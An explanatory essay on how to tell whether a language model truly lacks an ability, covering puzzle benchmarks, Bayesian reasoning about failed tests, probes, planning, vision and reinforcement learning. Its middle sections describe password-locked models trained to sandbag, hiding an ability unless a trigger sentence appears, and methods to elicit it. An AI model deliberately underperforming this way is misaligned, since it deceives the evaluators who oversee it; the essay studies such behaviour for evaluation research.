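Apple didn't test gpt-4.1-mini, so its success doesn't by itself show that the models in Apple's study could have done better. But Meyerson and colleagues also measured how often other models got single moves wrong. Of the proprietary models they compared, o3-mini, which Apple did test, had the lowest error rate. So o3-mini could evidently make the individual moves when given the procedure and the current position, whether or not a full solution by a system like MAKER counts as the model's own.

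### When voting makes things worse

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this problem in Checker Jumping. They tested newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, and put the best strategy for each puzzle in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step, so voting could correct its mistakes. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time.

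For o4-mini, most of these errors came from updating the board, not from choosing the move. On the hardest steps, the model would lose one checker from a long row of red ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé note that transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols. They suggest giving each checker its own number, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but they didn't test this.

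Their remedy, LEAD, uses voting only when repeated answers to a step disagree. It then asks the model to forecast eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before, and counts votes among the forecasts. With GPT-5.2, the results were:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Solved with ordinary voting | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
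| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 always failed with 15 checkers of each colour but nearly always succeeded with 16. A single bad step would produce this pattern, but a general inability to play the game or follow long procedures wouldn't. Different models had trouble with different steps.

GPT-5.2 got the hardest step with 15 checkers right 50% of the time when the request started just before that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The weights and the required move were the same in all three cases, so the model was able to make the move even when it failed to.

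With 17 checkers, though, GPT-5.2 used about 43.5 million tokens per solution under LEAD, compared with 2.1 million under ordinary voting. Pushkin and Abbé also changed how they collected votes at that size because they saw that GPT-5.2's votes would otherwise often agree on a wrong answer, so the 80% is a less independent result than the others.

They also asked for whole solutions in a single reply, with the strategy in the prompt and the position written out after every move. Requesting each move separately generally worked better, but on larger puzzles GPT-5.2 did better when it could make several moves per request.

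o4-mini and GPT-5.2 are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, may have difficulty with different steps, or with none.

### Which failures were the models' own?

| Failure | Most likely explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| River Crossing with six or more pairs and three seats | Test fault | The puzzle has no solution |
| Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks | Test fault | The list of moves doesn't fit in 64,000 tokens |
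| Single moves in the Tower of Hanoi | Poor elicitation | o3-mini rarely erred when it had the procedure and the position |
| Hard steps in Checker Jumping | Poor elicitation | GPT-5.2 got the same step right from an earlier starting point |
| Eight or more disks in one reply | Genuine limit on reliability | Wrong moves came early, and the algorithm didn't help |
| River Crossing with four or five pairs and three seats | Probably a genuine limit | Gemini handled much longer answers easily |
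| River Crossing with three pairs | Unclear | The puzzle is solvable and short |

The failure at eight disks looks like poor elicitation if the task is to make each move correctly, and like a real limit if the task is to write 255 correct moves in one reply without help. Shojaee and colleagues tested the second task, and MAKER doesn't show that models could do it. Their results are good evidence that models from early 2025 couldn't be trusted with long procedures, but much weaker evidence that those models had no general method, since a model can have a method and still make mistakes in following it.

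The failure with three pairs is harder to explain. The solution takes only 11 crossings, so neither the token limit nor compounding error is a plausible cause. A model that is 99% accurate per crossing would succeed about 90% of the time. In one reasoning trace for the puzzle with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet restated the rule about agents and then wrongly flagged a legal first crossing as illegal. If models failed at three pairs because they kept losing track of who was where, they should do better when the prompt tells them to list the people on each bank after every crossing. If they still failed with that help and a few worked examples, a missing ability would be the more likely explanation.

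## How can an ability be shown to be absent?

Even if a model failed the three-pair River Crossing puzzle with every fair kind of help, a tester couldn't be certain that it lacked the ability. The probability that the ability is absent depends on how often the tester's methods would have worked if the model had it.

### One success and many failures

A model has an ability, roughly, if it succeeds under some reasonable conditions. One success is therefore enough to establish the ability, provided that luck, memorisation and shortcuts don't explain it. A failure shows only that the conditions of that attempt weren't enough. The best-known statement of this point, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", comes from *GPT 3*, a 2020 page by the writer Gwern about experiments with OpenAI's model of that name.

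Gwern compares the problem to giving a child an IQ test. A child may do badly because she is afraid of the psychologist or speaks another language at home, but she is unlikely to do very well by accident. GPT-3, for example, scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. Worked examples usually help, but when GPT-3 translated from French, it did worse with ten examples in the prompt than with a plain prompt that had none, apparently because the examples looked like a story to continue.

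Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that absence is hard to show because there may be a working prompt that no one has found. Strict proof is possible only in special cases. For example, theoretical limits on long chains of steps in a single forward pass hold for any prompt, but they no longer apply once the model can write the steps out. For most abilities, testers can show at best that absence is probable.

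### How much a failed attempt counts

Suppose a tester thinks an ability is as likely to be absent as present, and has three methods that each reveal an existing ability 60% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the ability is absent in 500, and all three methods fail in those. In the other 500, the first method misses the ability 200 times. If the methods fail independently, the second misses 80 of those 200 and the third misses 32 of those 80. All three methods therefore fail in 532 cases, and the ability is absent in 500 of them, or 94%.

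In general, if *a* is the probability of absence at the start, *h* is the share of existing abilities that each method reveals, and *n* independent attempts have all failed, then:

$$P(\text{absent}\mid n\text{ failures})=\frac{a}{a+(1-a)(1-h)^{n}}$$

The result depends heavily on *h*, the hit rate. With even odds at the start:

| Hit rate of each method | After one failure | After three independent failures | After ten independent failures |
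|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 66% | 90% |
| 60% | 71% | 94% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 91% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Whether the methods fail independently matters just as much. If the three methods with a 60% hit rate always fail for the same reason, the second and third miss the same 200 cases as the first. The probability of absence then stays at its value after the first failure, which is 500 out of 700, or 71%.

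Real attempts usually fall in between. Suppose one existing ability in ten is blocked by something none of the tester's methods changes, such as a harness that drops old messages. Then 50 of the 500 existing abilities will never appear, and the probability of absence can't rise above 500 out of 550, or 91%, even after a thousand failures.

People will disagree about the starting probability because it is a matter of judgement. If a model does well on closely related tasks, the tester might start with only a 20% chance that the ability is absent, and three independent failures would then raise it to 80%. Models' uneven abilities make the starting probability harder to judge, since success on related tasks is a poorer guide for models than for people.

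### Prompts, samples, thinking time and tools

The easiest method is to vary the prompt. If a model keeps failing across prompts that differ in wording, layout, examples and answer format, that is evidence that it lacks the ability. But ten rewordings provide little more evidence than one prompt if they all demand a format that the grader can't read. It is better to vary the features of the prompt that might be causing the failure than to reword the same request many times.

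Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is:

$$(1-p)^{n}$$

If a model's true success rate were 3%, it would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so 100 straight failures are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 3%. A thousand straight failures are equally good evidence that it is below about 0.3%. These bounds apply only to the prompt and settings that the tester used, though. A commenter in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* explained that if the most probable token leads to a wrong answer, a model at temperature zero will repeat the mistake every time, even when random sampling followed by a ranking of the answers would nearly always give the right one. The commenter attributed some widely shared GPT-3 failures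 to this problem.

Sampling can also make a missing ability look present. A model that guesses on four-option questions will be right a quarter of the time, so testers have to compare a model's success rate with 25%, not with zero.

If accuracy stays flat as the thinking budget grows, and no replies are cut off at the limit, that is also evidence that the ability is absent. But it rules out only obstacles that more thinking can remove. A tester who had varied only GPT-6 Astra's thinking budget in the Standard harness would have badly underestimated the model, because it lacked memory of earlier turns.

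Giving a model tools can also help show whether it failed for lack of the ability being tested or for some other reason. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites an observation by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that models which fail without examples, tools or a scaffold often succeed with better elicitation. The tester should use tools to handle the parts of the task that aren't being tested. For example, if a model fails at planning a delivery route, the tester can give it a calculator to add up the distances. If the model still chooses bad routes, arithmetic wasn't the problem. This assumes that the model can use the tool, which the tester should check first on an easier question.

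### Testing the methods on planted abilities

None of this measures the hit rate. To do that, testers need models known to have an ability they don't show. Greenblatt and colleagues found only a few natural examples, so they made their own.

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned an open model to give good answers when the prompt contained a certain password, and to imitate the answers of a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which appeared at both ends of the prompt. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Because they could always check the model's score with the password, they knew how much performance there was to recover.

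The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights on four tasks. In the coding task, for example, the strong model was a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model and the weak one was Pythia-1B.

| Hidden ability | Method | How much came back |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, solving maths problems | Fine-tuning on good solutions | Nearly all, and often most of it after one example |
| Answering multiple-choice questions | Fine-tuning on correct answers | Nearly all, but a few hundred examples were needed for most of it |
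| Explaining errors in code | Fine-tuning on reference explanations | A large gap remained |
| Writing code, explaining errors in code | Training by reward, with no good examples | Most of it, if the weak answers were good enough to start from |
| Solving maths problems | Training by reward, with no good examples | Less, because the imitated model was too poor at maths |

Fine-tuning on a few good examples usually worked here, so its failure would have been strong evidence that an ability was absent. Some of its failures depended on the examples. The gap on explaining errors in code nearly disappeared when the examples came from the strong model instead of the reference explanations, which Greenblatt and colleagues think the locked model probably couldn't imitate well. When the examples came from a mediocre model, Llama-7B, the locked model's accuracy often stayed far below what it could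 reach with the password, however many examples it saw. A tester who has only mediocre examples may therefore mistake the limit they impose for the limit of the model's ability.

Training by reward has a different weakness. It strengthens good answers that the model happens to produce, so it can't work if the model never produces one.

*The Elicitation Game*, first presented in 2024, ran a similar test of methods that don't retrain the model, including prompting and *activation steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. The study used both ordinary password-locked models and a new kind based on circuit-breaking, a training technique that disrupts the model's internal activity on chosen inputs. Prompting and steering brought out the hidden ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions. They failed to do so on code generation, especially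 with the circuit-broken models. Combining methods improved the results.

The same method can thus have a high hit rate on one task and a low one on another. When prompting and steering fail to reveal an ability, the failure is much weaker evidence of absence if the task is writing programs than if it is choosing between four answers.

A newer study, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), changes the activity of selected attention heads in models with planted abilities. It still uses fine-tuning on a few correct examples as a strong baseline.

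These experiments test measuring methods and don't show how often ordinary models have undiscovered abilities. They probably overstate how often the methods would find an ability that a model fails to show for ordinary reasons. A password lock is a simple rule on top of an ability that the researchers had deliberately trained, so a little further training may undo the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues say that training may require far more examples when good answers are less prominent in the model, and that their results are therefore less informative about accidental elicitation failures than about deliberate underperformance.

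They tested part of this worry with small transformers that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Some had learned the lock from the beginning of training instead of receiving it afterwards. These could still be unlocked with a small number of examples, although they needed two to four times as many. The transformers had only 18 million weights and the task was artificial, so the results provide little evidence about a failure by a large modern model.

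In a related field, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of test data can make methods look better than they are. The paper studied ways to get truthful answers on tasks too hard for people to check, using either no labels or labels only for easier questions. The usual datasets contain equal numbers of true and false statements, have a clear answer for every item, and lack any other feature that stands out more than truth. On new datasets that each lacked one of these properties, no method worked reliably on any of them, and combining methods only partly helped.

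Suppose a method reveals 90% of planted abilities but only 60% of naturally hidden ones. If it fails once to reveal an ability in an ordinary model, the probability that the ability is absent rises from 50% to 71%. Using the rate for planted abilities would wrongly put that probability at 91%. Nobody has a good estimate of the rate for naturally hidden abilities.

### When training teaches the ability

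Fine-tuning has another problem that prompting mostly avoids, which is that it can succeed when the ability was absent. Suppose a certain amount of fine-tuning brings success in 90% of the cases where the ability was already there, and in 30% of those where it wasn't, because the examples teach it. From even odds, a success then raises the probability that the ability was there only to 75%:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.3}=0.75$$

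With less training, a model that lacks the ability is less likely to succeed, so success is better evidence that the ability was already present. But a model that has the ability may also be less likely to succeed, so failure is weaker evidence of absence. To interpret either result, a tester needs to know how much the model could have learned from the examples.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes a way to measure this. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records how surprising the model finds the correct answer. Surprise is counted in bits. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 costs six, because 64 is 2⁶. If *ℓᵢ* is the surprise at the *i*-th training answer and *L* is the trained model's average surprise at answers to new questions, the excess description length is:

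$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-L)$$

EDL measures how much information a model learns from the training examples that also helps it answer new questions. For example, two hypothetical models both start with a loss of six bits per answer and end at one bit. The first drops to one bit after a single example, so its EDL is 5 bits. The second improves steadily over 200 examples, so its loss averages 2.5 bits above the final level and its EDL is about 500 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the first probably needed only an indication of what the tester wanted, while the second seems to have learned the task.

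A single example can help a lot if the model already has the right method among a few candidates. When asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", all of which are correct in some sense. One example shows which kind of answer the tester wants, but it doesn't teach the model to add.

Teaching a model an ability usually takes examples that cover more of the task than eliciting one it already has. Suppose a task consists of 50 unrelated rules and the model knows none of them. If each example illustrates one rule at random, the trainer needs about 225 examples on average before every rule has appeared. Progress should be slow until the examples have covered most of the rules. If accuracy instead jumps on all 50 rules after examples of only three, the model can't have learned the other 47 from the examples.

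A model often learns a required phrase such as "The answer is" within a few examples, and its score jumps. If it then improves slowly over hundreds more, learning the format may have removed an obstacle early on, and the later examples may be teaching the ability itself. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends scoring only the words of the answer itself, so that learning the format doesn't hide the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching it.

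These are toy models of learning, and the EDL depends on the training procedure. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to language models, reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large share of a model's best performance when training elicits an existing ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to 50% of the performance gap that fuller training closes. So few weights can hardly store a new skill, so most of the recovered performance probably came from abilities the model already had.

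The number of training examples a model needs is, on its own, a poor guide to whether training taught an ability or elicited it. The password-locked models needed a few hundred examples to recover most of their performance on multiple-choice questions, even though they were built to have the ability already. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that one or a few programs were enough partly because a complete program can carry many more bits of information than the answer to a four-option question, which carries at most two.

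The content of the fine-tuning examples can be better evidence than their number. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both coding and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on good solutions from only one of the two. Its performance usually recovered on the other too. A model can't learn much geometry from programs, so the training must have revealed an ability that the model already had.

Examples from a weaker model work in a similar way. The locked model trained on Llama-7B's answers became more accurate than Llama-7B, so it can't have copied the extra accuracy from them. In two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's poor answers raised accuracy slightly, although a model can learn little from such answers.

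A tester can check whether an ability is absent by training the model on correct, varied examples that it is able to imitate, then testing it on parts of the task that the examples leave out. If accuracy rises only on the parts that the examples covered, the training probably taught the model those parts. A second model known to lack the ability is a useful control. If it improves as fast as the first model when trained on the same examples, success after training is weak evidence of what either model could do before.

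### Reading a model's internal states

A tester who can examine a model's internal activity can look for an ability even when the model's answers are wrong. A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict some fact from that activity. If a model fails to identify which cup a ball is under, but a probe can read the right cup from its activity, the model has at least kept track of the ball. If no probe does better than guessing, that is some evidence that the model lacks the ability.

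A probe may fail even though the information is present, if it is in a form too complicated for the probe to read. A probe may also succeed because it learned to work out the answer from the input. Researchers guard against this second problem by running the same probe on an untrained network or with shuffled labels. Even with those controls, a successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the network, and the network may not use it.

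Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, examined this in networks small enough for exact checks. They had about 40,000 weights and played a simple prediction game. In each round, the network saw four records, each of which put a weight in one of five slots. Only the total in the first slot mattered. A high total switched a hidden mode on, a low one switched it off, and a middling one left it alone. The network had to predict whether the next board would be low, middling or high:

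| Mode | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| On | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Tsiokos trained three networks on this prediction alone. After training, a simple probe could read the exact total in the first slot on 97–98% of new boards, up from 26–37% before. The networks' average error was also tiny. Yet none passed the full set of tests. On some specially built sequences of boards, their probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points, which is the error a network would make if it had the mode reversed.

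These errors don't prove that the networks ignored the total. They may have read the board correctly but failed to track the mode. In a later, more direct test of the connection, Tsiokos trained further networks to report the totals as well as make the prediction, without feeding the reported totals into the prediction. The reports were right for all five slots on 79–84% of boards. Still, each network misread hundreds of boards when making its predictions, even though its report had put the first slot in the right category.

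In a matched set of runs, Tsiokos then fed the reported totals into the prediction, either from a fixed copy or from the part of the network that was still learning. The number of misread boards, out of 24,435, fell in every run:

| Training run | Not connected | Fixed copy connected | Learning part connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 331 | 259 | 117 |
| 2 | 725 | 69 | 43 |
| 3 | 637 | 58 | 39 |

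The networks could compute much of what they needed, but some of it didn't reach the prediction. This gives testers a reason not to treat a readable signal as proof of an ability, or a wrong answer as proof that the information is missing. The connection didn't fully fix the problem, since none of the connected networks passed every test either. The evidence is also limited to three runs of each kind on one artificial game, and nobody knows whether large language models fail for the same reason.

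The experiment also shows how a probe can miss information. For the four slots that didn't matter, the simple probe's accuracy fell during training from an average of 30% to between 5% and 10%. A more flexible probe still read about 38% of those totals correctly. Someone using only the simple probe might have concluded that the network had discarded the information.

Language models show a similar gap between what probes can read and what the models say. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed four open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, for information about which capabilities a user's request required. The probes could read information that the models didn't state when asked. But the study used one fixed prompt with four examples, and the paper acknowledges that the models might have stated it with another prompt or more training. The study also didn't test whether the models use this information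 when they choose a tool.

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes to match. Tsiokos replaced the part of a network's activity that seemed to represent one slot's total with the corresponding part from another board. In 188 to 436 of 1,024 swaps, this also disturbed the total that the probe read for another slot, so the result couldn't show which information the network had used for its prediction. Tsiokos treats this as a failure of the test, not as evidence that the network ignored the totals.

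Even information that reaches the right part of a network can be hard to use. When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals as plain numbers, the three networks misread 317, 121 and 10 boards. With a separate input for each possible total, they misread 0, 0 and 2. He suggests, but has not tested, that plain numbers force a network to learn a precise boundary between neighbouring values such as 12 and 13. If a probe finds the information a model needs and the model still fails, presenting that information in another form is worth trying before concluding that the ability is absent.

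## Which gaps remain after strong elicitation, and which needed new training?

Few studies try enough kinds of help to make a missing ability the likely explanation of a failure. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so for planning, which here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as delivering packages by lorry and plane. The study tested open models with up to 27 billion weights on ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark that splits planning into eight tasks with 130 questions each.

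Some of the tasks involve a single step, such as listing the actions that are possible now or predicting what an action will change. Others require reasoning about every possible sequence of actions, such as naming an action that can never become possible or a "landmark", a fact that must be true at some point in every successful plan.

The models answered directly, reasoned step by step, or worked inside a coding agent that let them record in files the situations they had checked and the dead ends they had found.

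### Two planning abilities

Huang and colleagues analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has an ability *θ*, each question has a difficulty *b*, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference:

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta-b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The version that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities, and it multiplied their chances:

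$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\times\sigma(\theta_2-b_2)$$

The chances multiply, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on the first and 10% on the second answers correctly only 9.5% of the time. A version that added the two abilities fitted barely better than one with a single ability. Versions with three or four abilities predicted unseen answers slightly better, so the evidence for more than one ability is stronger than the evidence for exactly two.

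The first ability, which the researchers call "operational reasoning", matters most for single-step tasks and improved with model size and written reasoning. The second, "structural enumeration", is the ability to work through which situations can be reached. Model size had about 60 times as much effect on the first ability as on the second, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor the coding agent improved the second.

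A prompt asking models to reason about landmarks and reachable situations didn't reliably help either. On tasks that depend mainly on the second ability, the prompt improved most of the Qwen models but made all three Gemma models worse. On the quarter of questions that depended most on this ability, Qwen3.5-27B with the coding agent got 1% right.

In one earlier run, the model was asked to name an action that could never become possible, and it chose a flight that the plane could have made immediately. It applied the rule that planes fly only between airports, but it inferred which places were airports from the plane's location instead of using the list in the question.

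### Right answers that the model didn't give

Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the internal activity of the Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own verdicts were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong, which they call an "externalization failure". In another 18% both were wrong, which they call "latent absent".

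The contrast was largest on questions about what an action would change, where the probe was right 88% of the time and 45% of all cases were externalization failures. The probes did worse on the second ability, reaching 71% on which facts can become true but only about 58% on landmarks and on impossible actions. Huang and colleagues argue that better prompts can help when a model's internal states already separate good answers from bad ones. Those states contain much less useful information for the second ability, so the models may largely lack that ability.

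The 32% figure probably overstates how often the models held the right answer. They were wrong in half of all cases, and a probe that guessed "valid" or "invalid" at random would be right in about half of those, or 25% of the total. The probe's 58% accuracy is not much better than guessing. The labels also didn't predict which failures a model would correct when given the facts it needed. It corrected 14.3% of its "latent absent" failures and 12.2% of its externalization failures, which is no real difference.

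### Doing the search for the model

Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers took over part of the work. They had Qwen3.5-27B write a program to search the possible situations, or gave it a correct list of the reachable facts or actions. In another setup, the model analysed its failures and tried again.

| Task | Step-by-step reasoning | Own search program | Full list supplied | Analysing failures and retrying |
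|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts can become true | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% | 65.4% |
| Actions that can never become possible | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| Effects of an action | 76.2% | 13.1% | 74.6% | 82.3% |

On the first task, the model did better with the full list and worse with its own program. The program usually described the problem or searched it incorrectly. Whenever the search was correct, so was the final answer. Irrelevant text of the same length as the list made no difference, while a list altered to support a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 23 points, so the model was evidently using the list's contents. Gemma-4-12B showed the same pattern. So on this task, the models could use search results but couldn't reliably carry out the search.

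The other two tasks fit that account less well. The list didn't help with landmarks, but retrying raised accuracy by almost 12 points, which suggests that the model had some ability left to elicit. With impossible actions, even the full list brought accuracy only to 10%, so the search can't be the whole problem. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of that task was 69%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so recognising a right answer is evidently much easier for these models than finding one.

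Together, the experiments are good evidence that these models can't reliably search a space of possible situations. Huang and colleagues didn't test proprietary models such as GPT-5.5, and they acknowledge that larger models may have the ability.

### Pictures that are hard to describe

Among the leading models, visual perception is a better candidate for a lasting gap. On *BabyVision* (2026), a benchmark of visual skills that people develop before language, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while humans scored 94.1%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, also scored far below people on Zhang and colleagues' visual benchmark, and coding agents closed only part of the gap.

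Researchers have tried several remedies on related tests:

- **Worked examples.** On *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), a set of 6,000 simple generated images, the best model averaged 66.9%, and examples in the prompt made results worse.
- **Fine-tuning.** Training on Percept-V's images improved scores on that dataset but not on similar ones. On *VisRes Bench* (2025), fine-tuning brought moderate gains and left the models far below people.
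- **Replacing the picture with text.** The models in *VisRes Bench* reasoned well when they received a description of the scene in place of the image.
- **Changing the picture.** *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes an automated search for changes to the image that suit a particular model. These reduced some failures without any retraining.

The success with text descriptions indicates that reasoning isn't the main obstacle. *BabyVision* attributes the failures to a "verbalization bottleneck", in which the model in effect turns the picture into words and loses whatever is hard to describe. *VLMs Need Words* (2026), however, cites evidence that models' internal states often contain enough visual information to solve tasks they get wrong. Some of these failures may therefore come from poor use of information the model already has.

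Other gaps seem to need different training. A model that handles images usually combines a vision network with a language network, trained together on images with matching text. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that the combined model can fail to recognise a concept that both networks have learned if the paired training data lacked it. If so, rewording the prompt is unlikely to help, because the model never learned to connect images of the concept with the word for it.

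The Percept-V result also suggests a missing ability, since the improvement from fine-tuning didn't carry over to similar images. But no single study has tested all these remedies on the strongest models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of those models' gap would remain after them.

### Facts learned in one direction

The "reversal curse" once looked like a clear case of missing knowledge. A model might name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. According to *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), the problem appeared in models of every size.

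The reversed question has to be answerable from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always produce a valid question. For example, "Tom Cruise is an actor" isn't enough to identify which actor a question about "an actor" refers to.

The gap is smaller in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. But when the questions were multiple-choice, the reversed ones were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. Thinking before answering also narrowed the gap. The study concludes that the models know the facts in both directions but have trouble recalling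 them.

The multiple-choice result doesn't quite show that. A model that sees Tom Cruise among the options can recall his mother's name, which uses only the forward direction. Thinking may help in the same way, by letting the model generate candidates and check each one. Either way, the model has the information and can sometimes retrieve it without further training, so the reversal curse is now a poor example of a missing ability.

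*Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (2025) cites work in which researchers reversed the order of tokens or chunks of text in the training data. Models trained this way could learn facts in both directions. This method changes what the model learns, so it isn't elicitation.

### Success in at least one of *k* attempts

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell whether training has added an ability or brought out one the model already had. For mathematics and programming, the model typically produces many solutions, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

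To find out whether the untrained "base" model could already solve the same problems, researchers often let both models try many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@*k* is the average over its problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. The trained model solves the first in 90% and the second in 0.1%.

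| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 41.7% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 93.4% | 54.8% |

The trained model does far better when each model gets one attempt, but the base model does better when each gets a hundred. Training has made success more reliable on the first problem and rarer on the second.

In practice nobody knows *p*, so researchers draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how many groups of *k* would include at least one of them:

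$$\text{estimated pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses 256 answers per problem.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The best-known sceptical result comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with versions trained with RLVR, mainly using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt (*k* = 1), but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1%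 to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had reached correct answers by luck. They read each model's solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved. The base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a solution is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, raised pass@*k* at every *k*.

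*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this on a smaller scale. It examined 29 arithmetic problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning but answered correctly afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the early improvement came from learning the answer format, but longer training also modestly raised accuracy, from 30.0% to 40.8%, under grading that ignored format.

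The way the training works helps to explain these results. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training compares each attempt's reward *rᵢ* with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about +2.65 and each failure scores about −0.38, so training strengthens the successful solution. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems on which the model would need a new ability.

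In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help.

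Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After this warm-up, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more training steps, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

This is the most convincing evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability, at least to a small model. The programs had to pass every test, so luck can't explain the result. Repeated sampling is only one kind of elicitation, and a better prompt might have produced some solutions earlier. But it is hard to believe that a model that already had a working method would fail thousands of times and then need hundreds of training steps to use it.

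In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found about 20 problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to those problems, and then applied reinforcement learning more widely. Across five models, pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods, which would agree with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation. It is therefore unclear what reinforcement learning contributed.

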